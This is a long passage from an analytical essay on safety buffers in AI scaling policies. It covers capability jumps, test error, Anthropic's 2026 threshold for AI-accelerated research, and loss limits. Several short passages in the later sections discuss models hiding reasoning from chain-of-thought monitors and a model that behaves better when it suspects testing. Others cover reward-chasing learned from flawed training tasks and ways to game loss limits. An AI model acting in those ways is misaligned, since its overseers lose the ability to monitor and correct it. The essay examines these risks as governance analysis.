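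These yearly rates assume smooth growth, but a developer's best model improves in bursts, when it trains a new one. Take a 90-day training run that ends with nine times the effective compute of the previous model, which scored just below the trigger. If the compute builds up evenly, the new model matches the old one's compute on day 10, reaches four times that amount on day 40, and reaches six times, the end of the buffer, on day 60. So the test on day 40 leaves 20 days, not 2.2 months. If training continued during a six-week test, the model would pass the dangerous level about three weeks before the result came in.

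(This is a simplification. Anthropic noted that a half-trained model's performance may not rise in proportion to its compute, and some of its abilities only appear after post-training.)

### A jump between two tests

Mythos Preview is the best-measured example of a jump in a dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, and the model came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. At ninefold growth a year, seven months of progress is a factor of

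$$9^{7/12} \approx 3.6$$

If that jump came on top of an untested fourfold gain, the total would be about 14-fold. A developer whose last model was just below the trigger would overshoot the dangerous level by a factor of 2.4.

This conversion is rough because it treats a month of progress on a hacking index as equal to a month of growth in effective compute, and the two may not match. The jump also has to be one that the developer's measure of effective compute doesn't capture, such as a gain from post-training. Otherwise the fourfold rule would require a test partway through the jump.

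The fourfold gain is a worst case as well, because Anthropic's 2023 policy also required a test every three months. At the ninefold rate, the three-month test would normally come first, and the fourfold rule would matter mainly during a fast training run. The next table shows the combined gain for different testing rules. The three jumps are Epoch's central estimate for Mythos Preview and the two ends of its 90 percent range, 3 and 13 months.

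| Tests come after | Growth before the test | With a 3-month jump | With a 7-month jump | With a 13-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fourfold gain | 4 | 6.9 | 14 | 43 |
| Six months | 3 | 5.2 | 11 | 32 |
| A twofold gain | 2 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 22 |
| Three months | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 19 |
| No gap at all | 1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 11 |

A sixfold buffer is wide enough only for the entries below 6. With tests every three months, the seven-month jump slightly exceeds the buffer, even with no time allowed for a response. Testing more often helps a lot, but it doesn't make the jump smaller. A jump at the top of Epoch's range would take a model through the whole buffer even if the developer had only just tested the previous model.

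Part of the jump may have happened during Mythos Preview's development. Epoch distinguishes an early internal version from the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of trend, so the later version gained roughly four more months of progress. A developer that tested only the early version would have seen less than half of the jump.

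Post-training could produce larger jumps. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined improved results on some test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Applying one such technique to a model just below the trigger would use up almost all of a sixfold buffer, with no new training run. This probably overstates the danger, since most of the gains were confined to particular tasks, but one of those tasks could be the dangerous one.

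### Errors in the tests

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), one basic limit of current testing is that it can't set an upper bound on a model's abilities. Errors are therefore mostly underestimates, which are the dangerous kind. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative margin above it, but doesn't say how large the margin should be.

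Test results can depend heavily on how much computation testers allow. Anthropic's 2023 tests of autonomy had a budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt, about the cost of a human expert for eight hours, with room to raise it. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack now costs an estimated $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so a $1,000 limit would cut it short. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising such limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast the best ones seem to be improving. A developer with a low limit could therefore underestimate both its current model's capability and the rate of improvement.

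Tests also stop distinguishing between models once scores get close to the maximum. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had this problem, according to Epoch AI, and the gap between the two models became clear only on newer, harder tests.

This is hard to quantify. The error that ErnestScribbler found in individual time horizons equals about four months of progress. METR's own uncertainty is wider. Its upper estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about nine months of progress above its central estimate.

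### Adding up the terms

With the four-month error, tests every three months, six weeks to confirm a result and a jump like Mythos Preview's, the condition gives:

| Term | Months | Factor of effective compute at ninefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Time between tests | 3 | 1.7 |
| Response time | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Measurement error | 4 | 2.1 |
| Jump | 7 | 3.6 |
| Total | 15.5 | 17 |

So the buffer would have to be about 17-fold. If the developer also wanted to finish its safeguards without halting, the response time would rise to 6.5 months and the buffer to about 43-fold.

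Adding the terms may be too cautious, because the worst error and the worst jump probably won't happen together. If the two are independent, a common approximation is to add their squares and take the square root, which gives about 8 months instead of 11. The buffer would then be about tenfold, still well above sixfold.

The jump is the largest and least well-known term in the table. A developer can choose how often it tests, practise responding faster, measure the growth rate (though this may later change), and estimate part of the measurement error by repeating tests with better elicitation. But the seven-month figure for the jump comes from one model and one kind of ability, with a range from 3 to 13 months. The condition also requires the size of the largest plausible jump, not just of one that has already happened.

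### Why the real buffer may be wider than it looks

The strongest reason to doubt these numbers is that effective compute may be a poor measure of a given danger. If the ability to write exploits depends mainly on reinforcement learning, a sixfold increase in pretraining compute might barely affect it, and a sixfold buffer could last for years. The ability could also improve sharply while effective compute hardly changes.

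Even within hacking, the size of the jump depends on the test. AISI reported that Mythos Preview continued to improve in capture-the-flag contests, where a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, but improved significantly in multi-step simulated attacks. A developer might do better to set the buffer in units of the dangerous task itself, such as steps completed, although it would then have to find out how many steps a new model might gain at once.

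Another reason is that the test may be much easier than the dangerous task. Anthropic counted one success in ten tries as a pass because it thought a model that could do this could probably be improved a lot without much difficulty. On METR's curve for GPT-5, the difference between 10 and 50 percent reliability corresponds to almost four doublings of task length, or about 14 months at the recent pace. If a model becomes dangerous only at 50 percent reliability on tasks like these, the scoring rule alone provides more room than the nominal sixfold buffer.

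This could well have made the 2023 policy work in practice. But Anthropic had not measured how much room its tests left, and it had promised in the policy to rebuild any test that turned out to leave more than a sixfold buffer. The extra width was therefore accidental, and Anthropic could not rely on it to protect against jumps.

### Research on sizing safety margins

Little published work addresses how wide a safety margin for advanced AI should be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. How much warning this gives depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability is measured by task length and an expert-level model can do 40-hour tasks, halfway is 20 hours. That is one doubling below expert level, or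 less than four months at the recent pace.

The formal model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, is more useful for working out a size. It places danger on a single scale and gives the tests a sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which they pick up danger along that scale. If the sensitivity is constant, the chance that the tests have missed a crossing by the time the model is a distance d past it is

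$$P(\text{missed}) = e^{-rd}$$

To apply this to a buffer, let the crossing be the trigger and measure d in doublings of effective compute. A sixfold buffer is about 2.6 doublings. The sensitivities in this table are invented, since nobody has measured one on this scale:

| Sensitivity per doubling | Chance of missing the trigger throughout a sixfold buffer | Buffer needed for a 1 percent chance |
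|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | about 590-fold |
| 1 | 7.5% | about 24-fold |
| 2 | 0.6% | about 5-fold |

Doubling the sensitivity from 0.5 to 1 reduces the necessary buffer from 590-fold to 24-fold, so better tests can help far more than a wider buffer. Bova and colleagues admit that estimating the sensitivity accurately will usually be hard. They also recommend splitting effort between tests near the models' current level and tests of much more severe dangers. The tests of severe dangers limit how late a developer can notice that a model has crossed a threshold, which is especially useful after a jump in capability. A developer with only the easier tests would see a perfect score and not know how far past them the model had gone.

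Other industries often start by deciding how rare a disaster should be. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) cite a survey of official tolerances for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The maximum tolerable frequency ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years, and the frequency considered broadly acceptable was generally a hundred times lower. They tentatively suggest a similar hundredfold gap in risk between Anthropic's level 3 and level 4 thresholds.

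That margin applies to the probability of a disaster rather than to a model's abilities, so it can't replace a buffer, but it could help set one. Suppose society accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe from a new model, and one missed trigger in a hundred leads to a catastrophe. The chance of a miss then can't exceed 1 percent, which requires a 24-fold buffer at a sensitivity of 1. At the broadly acceptable level, the limit falls to 0.01 percent and the buffer grows to about 590-fold. The required buffer depends on two numbers nobody knows, and a handful of observed jumps is too few to estimate how often a one-in-10,000 surprise occurs.

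The European code suggests a more practical starting point. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code, lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties that a safety margin must account for. A developer could record how far each new model landed from its forecast and widen the buffer after every large miss. The code also requires developers to report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. At a ninefold annual rate, six months brings a threefold gain, but at double that pace it brings a ninefold gain, so a developer that tested only for these updates could exceed a sixfold buffer between tests.

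Davidson and colleagues proposed research on whether post-training gains have a ceiling and how quickly they grow each year. Either answer would help limit the jump term. They also thought a developer might need a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers were enhancing its models and could cut off risky uses. That makes sense for a model that customers reach through the developer's own service, but it wouldn't work if the weights were stolen.

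### What a wider buffer costs

With a 17-fold buffer and tests every three months, the trigger would normally fire 12.5 to 15.5 months before the models became dangerous. If the safeguards took 6.5 months, they would be ready at least six months early even if training never stopped. A rule like Anthropic's in 2023, under which training pauses until the safeguards are ready, would therefore cause a long halt that proved unnecessary whenever there was no large jump or error. It would also halt training over abilities that later stalled short of the dangerous level.

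During a 6.5-month halt, a competitor growing at the ninefold rate would multiply its effective compute by about 3.3. Partly for this reason, Anthropic now argues that a careful developer pausing alone could make the world less safe.

A very early trigger also makes it harder to know which safeguards to build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that it is hard to anticipate which protections will suit abilities far beyond those of current models. A developer might spend the first few months of its lead time on the wrong ones.

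A developer can avoid some of this burden if the outer edge of the buffer triggers only the safeguards and more frequent testing, and a second trigger closer to the danger starts the halt. But the second trigger needs a buffer too. Even if the developer tested continuously and could stop training instantly, the four-month error and the seven-month jump would add up to 11 months, or about 7.5-fold growth in effective compute.

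## Did the 2026 threshold for AI-accelerated research give early warning?

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research gave some warning, but probably months later than the company's evidence allowed. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in existing ones. But in August, its private estimate of the speed-up was already just below twofold, the level the threshold requires. Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to pause, and the delay it announced on 30 November was voluntary.

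### What "observe or expect" means

Under Anthropic's policy, its models meet the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities.

The threshold requires the rate of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

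The threshold's first wording, from February 2026, was ambiguous. It referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in capabilities, which is much harder to reach.

The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the faster progress shows up in finished models. But the definition doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be or how far ahead it should look. A 60 percent chance of doubling within three months might count, and so might a 90 percent chance within two years.

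### From the first doubts to the declaration

In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its previous policy's threshold for dangerous research ability, but said this was already getting harder to establish and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but did not think the report had shown this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully. METR recommended adding indicators that would change earlier.

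Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) used leading indicators. The company published it on 14 August, with a cut-off date of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold.

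The private version was closer to the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

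Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe the issue to investors. Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus with the safety report on its newest model:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
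| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model doesn't meet the threshold, but this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two entries can both be true, though they look contradictory. The system card is about one model, while the amendment is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

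### How METR measured the speed-up

On the same day as its review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, from mid-August to late October Anthropic gave METR internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

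The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well.

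Most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if it was 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

Early warning is difficult partly because a faster trend takes time to detect. Suppose scores normally rise by 14 points a year, as the best ECI scores did after September 2024. Doubling that rate adds about 1.2 points a month. Record-setting models had already strayed from Epoch's trend line by up to 2.2 points, so the extra progress would take about two months to exceed the usual scatter. Even then, a single unusually good model would look much like a lasting acceleration.

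Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models might see only a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR therefore dated models by when most employees could use them, not by their public release. An outsider who relies on public releases will see the change later and will miss any model the company keeps for itself.

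On the other side, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it is.

METR also had to work out what caused the acceleration. Brinsa reports that it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but METR estimated subjectively that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share of the 0.9 increase was about 0.7, so by this simple calculation AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That could still satisfy the policy, because automation has to account for only a substantial part of the doubling.

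Whether Anthropic had observed a doubling thus depended on the difference between 1.9 and 2, which is much smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

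This concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster AI research could speed AI up. But secrecy is a particular problem when a company can meet the threshold based on what it expects future models to do. Zinner notes that the material METR couldn't share included forecasts of future models' performance, and Anthropic's declaration rests on expectations of that kind. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, so outsiders can't calculate how much lead time the declaration gave.

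Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have liked fewer redactions. He backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report.)

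On a logarithmic scale, the growth of effective compute is the sum of the growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency:

$$g = g_{\text{compute}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}$$

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. To make overall progress f times as fast, algorithms must improve s times as fast, where

$$s = f + (f-1)\,\frac{g_{\text{compute}}}{g_{\text{algorithms}}}$$

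In the policy's example of ninefold yearly growth, the two contribute equally, so the fraction equals 1. Doubling overall progress then requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates this multiple at about 2.5 to 3, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, making algorithmic progress s times as fast requires s² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times as much for s between 2 and 3.

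The table applies the same formulas to other speed-ups, again assuming that compute and algorithms normally contribute equally and that AI causes all of the acceleration:

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 3.0 | 5.0 | 25 |

Cotra then adjusts for good ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months of this, the gain in labour is about tenfold. This is more like each researcher fitting ten working days into every calendar day than each having nine assistants.

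Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the square root, which is an exponent of 0.5. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take only 3.7 times the labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take 21 times the labour. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and METR's own range for the overall speed-up adds to that uncertainty.

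### Early or late?

The threshold arguably gave early warning. Anthropic declared it met without relying on observations of current models, only a day after judging, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 didn't meet it. If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic could still have been waiting in November. Zinner explains that benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so letting expectations count is a sensible way to get an earlier decision.

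But the doubling may already have happened. The judgement about Mythos 5.2 covers only one model, and Zinner notes that the 10 November amendment removed a statement that Anthropic hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Four days before the declaration, Cotra wrote that METR's findings and the policy's wording suggested Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

It is also hard to see why Anthropic didn't expect a doubling in August. Its private estimate was just below two, and its models were still improving. According to Zinner, the report stated that these models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going, though Anthropic could have expected the acceleration to fade because it was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress in 2025. To still expect less than a doubling, Anthropic had to believe that AI's contribution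 would stop growing just short of a doubling, or that its estimate was well above the true rate.

The public evidence was much weaker. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. In July, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic models and assuming the code was of the same quality, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagreed.

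Even if both speed-ups were real, neither would have been enough to reach the threshold. Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling research labour makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress 1.5 times as fast. This fits what outsiders expected at the time, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who according to Mowshowitz had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In July, an outsider had little reason to think the threshold was close, but Anthropic had figures that put it within a few percent.

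If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, its declaration came almost four months late. At double the normal pace, effective compute grows about fourfold in that time, which is as much as Anthropic's earlier policies allowed between full tests. If the true speed-up in July was lower, as most of the researchers believed, the declaration was less late or not late at all. The doubling probably hadn't happened yet, but that is a weak defence, because a threshold that counts an expected doubling should be met before the doubling happens.

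Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes detecting changes sooner by tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures could change before the models that AI is helping to build are finished.

### What the November delay covers

News outlets described the 30 November announcement differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The second description matches Rojas's quotes from Anthropic's chief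 executive, Dario Amodei. Existing models remain available.

The difference between withholding a finished model and delaying pretraining matters for this threshold because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is where the danger of runaway research lies. Anthropic already had an unreleased model in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company didn't plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, but wasn't slowing development broadly. Delaying pretraining postpones the next generation of models, although researchers can keep improving existing ones.

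Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). This gives testers some time, but much less than the six weeks assumed earlier for confirming a worrying result.

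The policy didn't require the delay. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment more systematically, and publish the results. Its promises to delay apply only under certain conditions concerning competitors. Anthropic has made clear since April that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

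Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei attributed the delay to a "higher standard of safety", not to a specific incident. The extra time is for improving alignment and the security of the model's weights. The declaration on 10 November may have influenced the decision, but the policy doesn't require a pause when a threshold is met.

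Critics wanted much more than six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. In a 2023 open letter about much weaker models, the Future of Life Institute had already called for a pause of at least six months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he is convinced that the industry needs to slow down now.

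Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors at least didn't punish the company for a short delay. They might react differently to an indefinite one.

### A shorter reach for every other forecast

Faster research also reduces the warning that every other trigger gives. The 17-fold buffer worked out earlier covered 15.5 months of progress at the normal pace, including 4.5 months for waiting between tests and confirming a result. If the pace doubled, those 4.5 months would use up 9 months of normal progress, so the buffer would have to cover 20 months of normal progress, or about 39-fold. At the doubled pace, it would last only ten months.

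The lead time in a forecast by date shrinks in the same way. A dangerous ability that is two years away at the normal pace is one year away at double the pace. If the pace doubles again after six months, the remaining year of normal progress takes three months, and the ability arrives after nine months in total.

Nobody knows whether the acceleration will continue. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent it, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, sooner than even the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had projected. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress well before then. Until the bottlenecks are clearer, a developer that sets its buffers by last year's pace risks getting half the lead time it planned for.

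## Can a trigger work without forecasting particular abilities?

A developer can limit a general quantity, such as loss, research computing or the speed at which it starts using new models to develop their successors, without knowing which dangerous ability comes next. Each limit protects against some surprises but not others. Deciding where to set the limit and what would justify lifting it still requires some forecasting.

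### A common limit on loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he also proposed a rule, which Davidmanheim quotes. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and then they would set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads a reasoning model's written working for signs of trouble.

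Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which transformative abilities to expect at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them yet. A loss limit of 0.71 would keep models from gaining any of these abilities, as long as the abilities depend on pretraining.

There isn't much time to agree on a trigger. OpenAI's best unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November. At the 2026 rate, the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

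Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with a lower base loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. A loss limit therefore directly restrains reasoning that nobody can read, which is a good reason to link the limit to monitoring. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its loss relates to the length of task its models can do without written reasoning. With those figures, companies could set a limit based on how much hidden reasoning they are willing to accept, instead of guessing where unknown abilities begin.

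The proposal still doesn't set a number for the first limit or specify who would judge whether a company has crossed it. OpenAI employees told critics that it wasn't a specific proposal yet.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself named: losses are hard to compare across companies, they aren't tied to tests a developer can act on, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

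Davidmanheim explains one reason for the comparison problem. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower and its models would look closer to any fixed limit. The usual correction is to spread the loss over characters instead of tokens:

$$\text{loss per character} = \text{loss per token} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{characters}}$$

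Suppose a passage has 4,000 characters. One company's tokenizer cuts it into 1,000 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.75 per token. A second company's tokenizer cuts it into 1,500 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.50 per token. Both models have a loss of 0.1875 per character, so they predict the passage equally well, but a rule that stops companies when loss falls below 0.6 per token would stop only the second.

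OpenAI's staff replied that this adjustment isn't hard, and Ivanov made it for his 19 open models. The companies would also need to test on the same text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble fairly easily. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

Even a corrected loss is an imperfect guide to ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower loss isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose two models each choose between two words ten times. The first gives the right word a probability of 99 percent nine times and 0.1 percent once, for an average loss of 0.70. The second gives it 60 percent eight times and 40 percent twice, for an average loss of 0.59. The second model has the lower loss but makes two mistakes,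 while the first makes one.

Companies could avoid the comparison. Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the proposal in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Each company could then measure itself against its own best model. But this would preserve any lead the strongest company had, so its competitors might not sign.

Larsen and colleagues aren't worried about the missing link to tests or the unknown lowest loss. They treat both as questions of when to impose a limit, and they would impose one now because alignment, security and society aren't ready for AI that improves itself. That reply will persuade only people who already want to slow down.

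### Progress outside pretraining, and false losses

Kaplan agrees that companies need shared measures for slowing down but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit, including Pachocki's own point that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. If Ivanov's results for open models carry over to closed ones, a loss limit could at best cut progress to about half its normal pace (his range is 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov adds that half might even be the right amount.

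Another drawback is that a company can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists some of the ways Kaplan mentions, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or using a method other than next-word prediction. None of these has to weaken the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but to get a worse score on a general index like the ECI, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

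Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to find subtler ones they would have to read training code and datasets, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. It may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company changes its training objective for ordinary research reasons. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

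Kaplan's remaining objection is that a loss limit could make models less safe, because companies would put more reinforcement learning into smaller base models. In Anthropic's experience, flaws in the reinforcement learning tasks can teach a model to chase scores. According to 机器之心, Anthropic ran an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67.

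This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. A stronger base model can also hide more of its reasoning, which worries OpenAI. However, OpenAI's own study found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows, which gives Kaplan some support. Limiting only pretraining could therefore slow one threat to monitoring while speeding up another.

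Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that he sees these as fitting with a waiting period after each new model is trained. The added measurements would detect gains from reinforcement learning. But a company must finish training a model before it can measure the finished model, so these measurements give less lead time than loss does. A general index can also miss a jump in one ability, as the ECI missed the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

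### Unused progress

A company that is not allowed to train a better model can still learn how to train one. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated, unused knowledge an overhang. Thieves could steal it and use it at once. If the limit ended or the company broke its promise, it could catch up very quickly, perhaps almost to where it would have been without the limit.

Ivanov's figures suggest that a year-long limit on loss would hold back about 6.4 of the 13.3 ECI points that the best open reasoning models gained each year. If research continued at full speed and the company applied all of it to its next model, that model could gain those points at once, a jump equal to nearly six months of normal progress. After a two-year limit, the jump would equal almost a year of progress, more than the seven months that the 17-fold buffer allowed for. Although the limit protects against surprises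 while it is in force, ending it can cause a large one unless developers lift it in small stages.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, even as Pachocki stated it. They argue that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, that the delay is worth having unless faster progress afterwards outweighs it, and that developers may lift the limit only gradually or never. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. They also think that once companies have accepted one real limit, it should be easier to add others. They would be much keener on the proposal if those included limits on research into better training methods.

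Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks limiting what models can do is a fundamentally bad way to slow AI, because the limits should apply to research. He prefers caps on research computing or delays before companies use new models.

### Limits on the speed of research

Amodei proposes a delay of that sort in his November essay. One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

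A required waiting period after each generation limits how fast AI models can build their successors, whatever abilities those models turn out to have. If each model could build its successor in ten days, a chain of models could reach 36 generations in a year without a waiting period, but only five with a 60-day wait after each generation.

Today's models are far from that speed, so the wait would delay them much less. The table gives median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

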